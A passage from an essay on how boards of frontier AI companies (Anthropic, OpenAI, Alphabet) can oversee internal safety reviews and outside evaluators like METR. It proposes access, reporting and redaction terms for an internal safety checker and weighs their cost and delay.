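METR needed the private report to discover how far the public sentence was from what Anthropic's staff believed. Testing the released models would not have revealed the gap. Access to internal documents was more useful here than access to the models, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased ones.

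METR could also know something that it can't publish, so readers have to trust METR. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that they shouldn't, because METR is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

The reviews from May and November count against the idea that METR tells Anthropic what it wants to hear. They don't resolve the concern about revocable authority, and the canceled check on computing power supports that concern. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

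Anthropic has since promised better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, it announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. The report also says METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

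Yet Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, published three weeks later. The most likely explanation is that the work began in August under older terms. The next assessment will be a better test of the promise.

Most of this difficulty doesn't apply when the reader is a director. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that rivals might learn from the removed material, and its own directors aren't rivals. The directors should ask for METR's full findings and a list of every request that managers declined.

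### What the three boards can see now

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is stronger than it was when OpenAI announced it in May 2024. Altman left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments that the committee would stay with the nonprofit that controls the business and could halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. Kolter doesn't sit on the business's board, but he may attend its meetings and receive the information it gets about safety.

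That last right is only as useful as the information the business's directors receive. If they get a slide with "passed safety review" on it, Kolter gets the same slide. Any report the committee requires from leadership is also leadership's own account.

Anthropic's directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust get the Risk Reports with the staff's criticism attached. The Trust can elect a majority of the directors, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it would also get notice of actions that could significantly alter the business. Both bodies depend on managers to send them all of these documents. They should have received the version of the August report that includes the words "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor", and a director who compares the private and public versions can do a small part of METR's job herself.

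Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and its leaders answer to Alphabet's managers. Under the February 2025 version of its safety framework, internal councils reviewed the company's response to a dangerous capability. Alphabet's directors oversee a search engine, a cloud business and many other businesses, and their Audit and Compliance Committee handles many of the company's major risks. In 2024, shareholders voted down a proposal to add AI oversight to that committee's charter (Alphabet's founders hold a majority of the votes). Alphabet's directors have the same right to inspect records as any Delaware director, but of the three boards, theirs has the least visible arrangement for telling directors that there is something to inspect.

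### Terms of access

A board can fix much of this with a resolution of about a page. For M's company, it might include these terms:

1. The checker can open every release index, decision, dissent, deployment list and system log without asking a manager. The systems log what she opens, but only the committee can read that log.
2. She reads hazardous material in a secure room, with a specialist if she needs one. The security team may control how she reads it, but may not decide whether she can.
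3. She may speak to any reviewer alone, and any reviewer may approach her first. Managers may not ask either of them what they discussed, or punish a reviewer for talking to her.
4. If anyone refuses a request, narrows it or leaves it unanswered for three working days, she tells the committee within two more. She records what she asked for, who refused and why.
5. Managers may correct factual errors in her report but not change its conclusions. The committee gets her draft when they do.
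6. Only the committee can cancel a check, and the minutes must contain its reason.

The log in the first term records which files the checker opens, in order to catch misuse. Managers shouldn't see it, because a product team that knows which files the checker has opened can alter related ones before the checker reads them.

Private conversations would have helped in the dispute about OpenAI's lawyers. A director with a right to call Jason Kwon could have asked him whether the legal department had exempted the new model from review. At M's company, the dissenting reviewer could tell the checker whether anyone had run the extra test she wanted of the data filter. She might hesitate to write that in an email her manager would see.

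The duty to report refusals is the term that takes the least work and is perhaps the most useful. One refusal can have a good explanation, but five about the same feature are a finding even if the checker never sees any of that feature's file. Under the same rule, Anthropic's directors would have been told about the canceled check there and given a reason for it.

An outside auditor needs these terms in her contract. The contract should also cover publication by requiring the company to list, before the work starts, the categories of information it may redact, and by allowing her to say publicly whether the redactions removed support for her conclusions.

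### Leaks, cost, delay and expertise

The checker rarely needs to see model weights or a recipe for a toxin. Executives will worry that more readers means more leaks, and for material like that they are right. But to confirm that the review body approved fine-tuning, she needs the decision, the manifest and the deployment log, which would be of little use to a terrorist and only modest use to a competitor. Secrecy also tends to cause leaks. The public knows about the three GPT-4 enhancements because insiders talked to a reporter.

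The workload is small by these companies' standards. METR's eleven weeks of work took about 28 person-weeks, or roughly half a year for one person. For a company with 200 releases a year, the reading plan in the previous section covers 42 files, which would take one auditor about two months at up to a day per file. Engineers also have to build and maintain the matching program, and specialists are expensive, so a company with ten employees and no frontier model shouldn't copy all of this.

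Delay is a more serious objection, because a committee that meets quarterly could hold up a launch for weeks if it had to approve each one. The committee shouldn't have to, because the review body makes that decision and the checker normally reads the file afterwards. For major releases, she can confirm before launch that the eight required records exist, which takes an hour or two if they do. If any are missing, the company's own rules would already delay the launch.

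Most directors can't judge a safety test, but they can check whether the review body approved a product before customers got it. For harder questions, they can hire an adviser, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert they chose with reasonable care. The adviser should work for the committee and have no bonus that depends on the launch. Directors who are experts themselves still need to read the reports they receive. Clovis had directors who knew drug development well, and the court counted that against them because they could be expected to understand what the reports meant.
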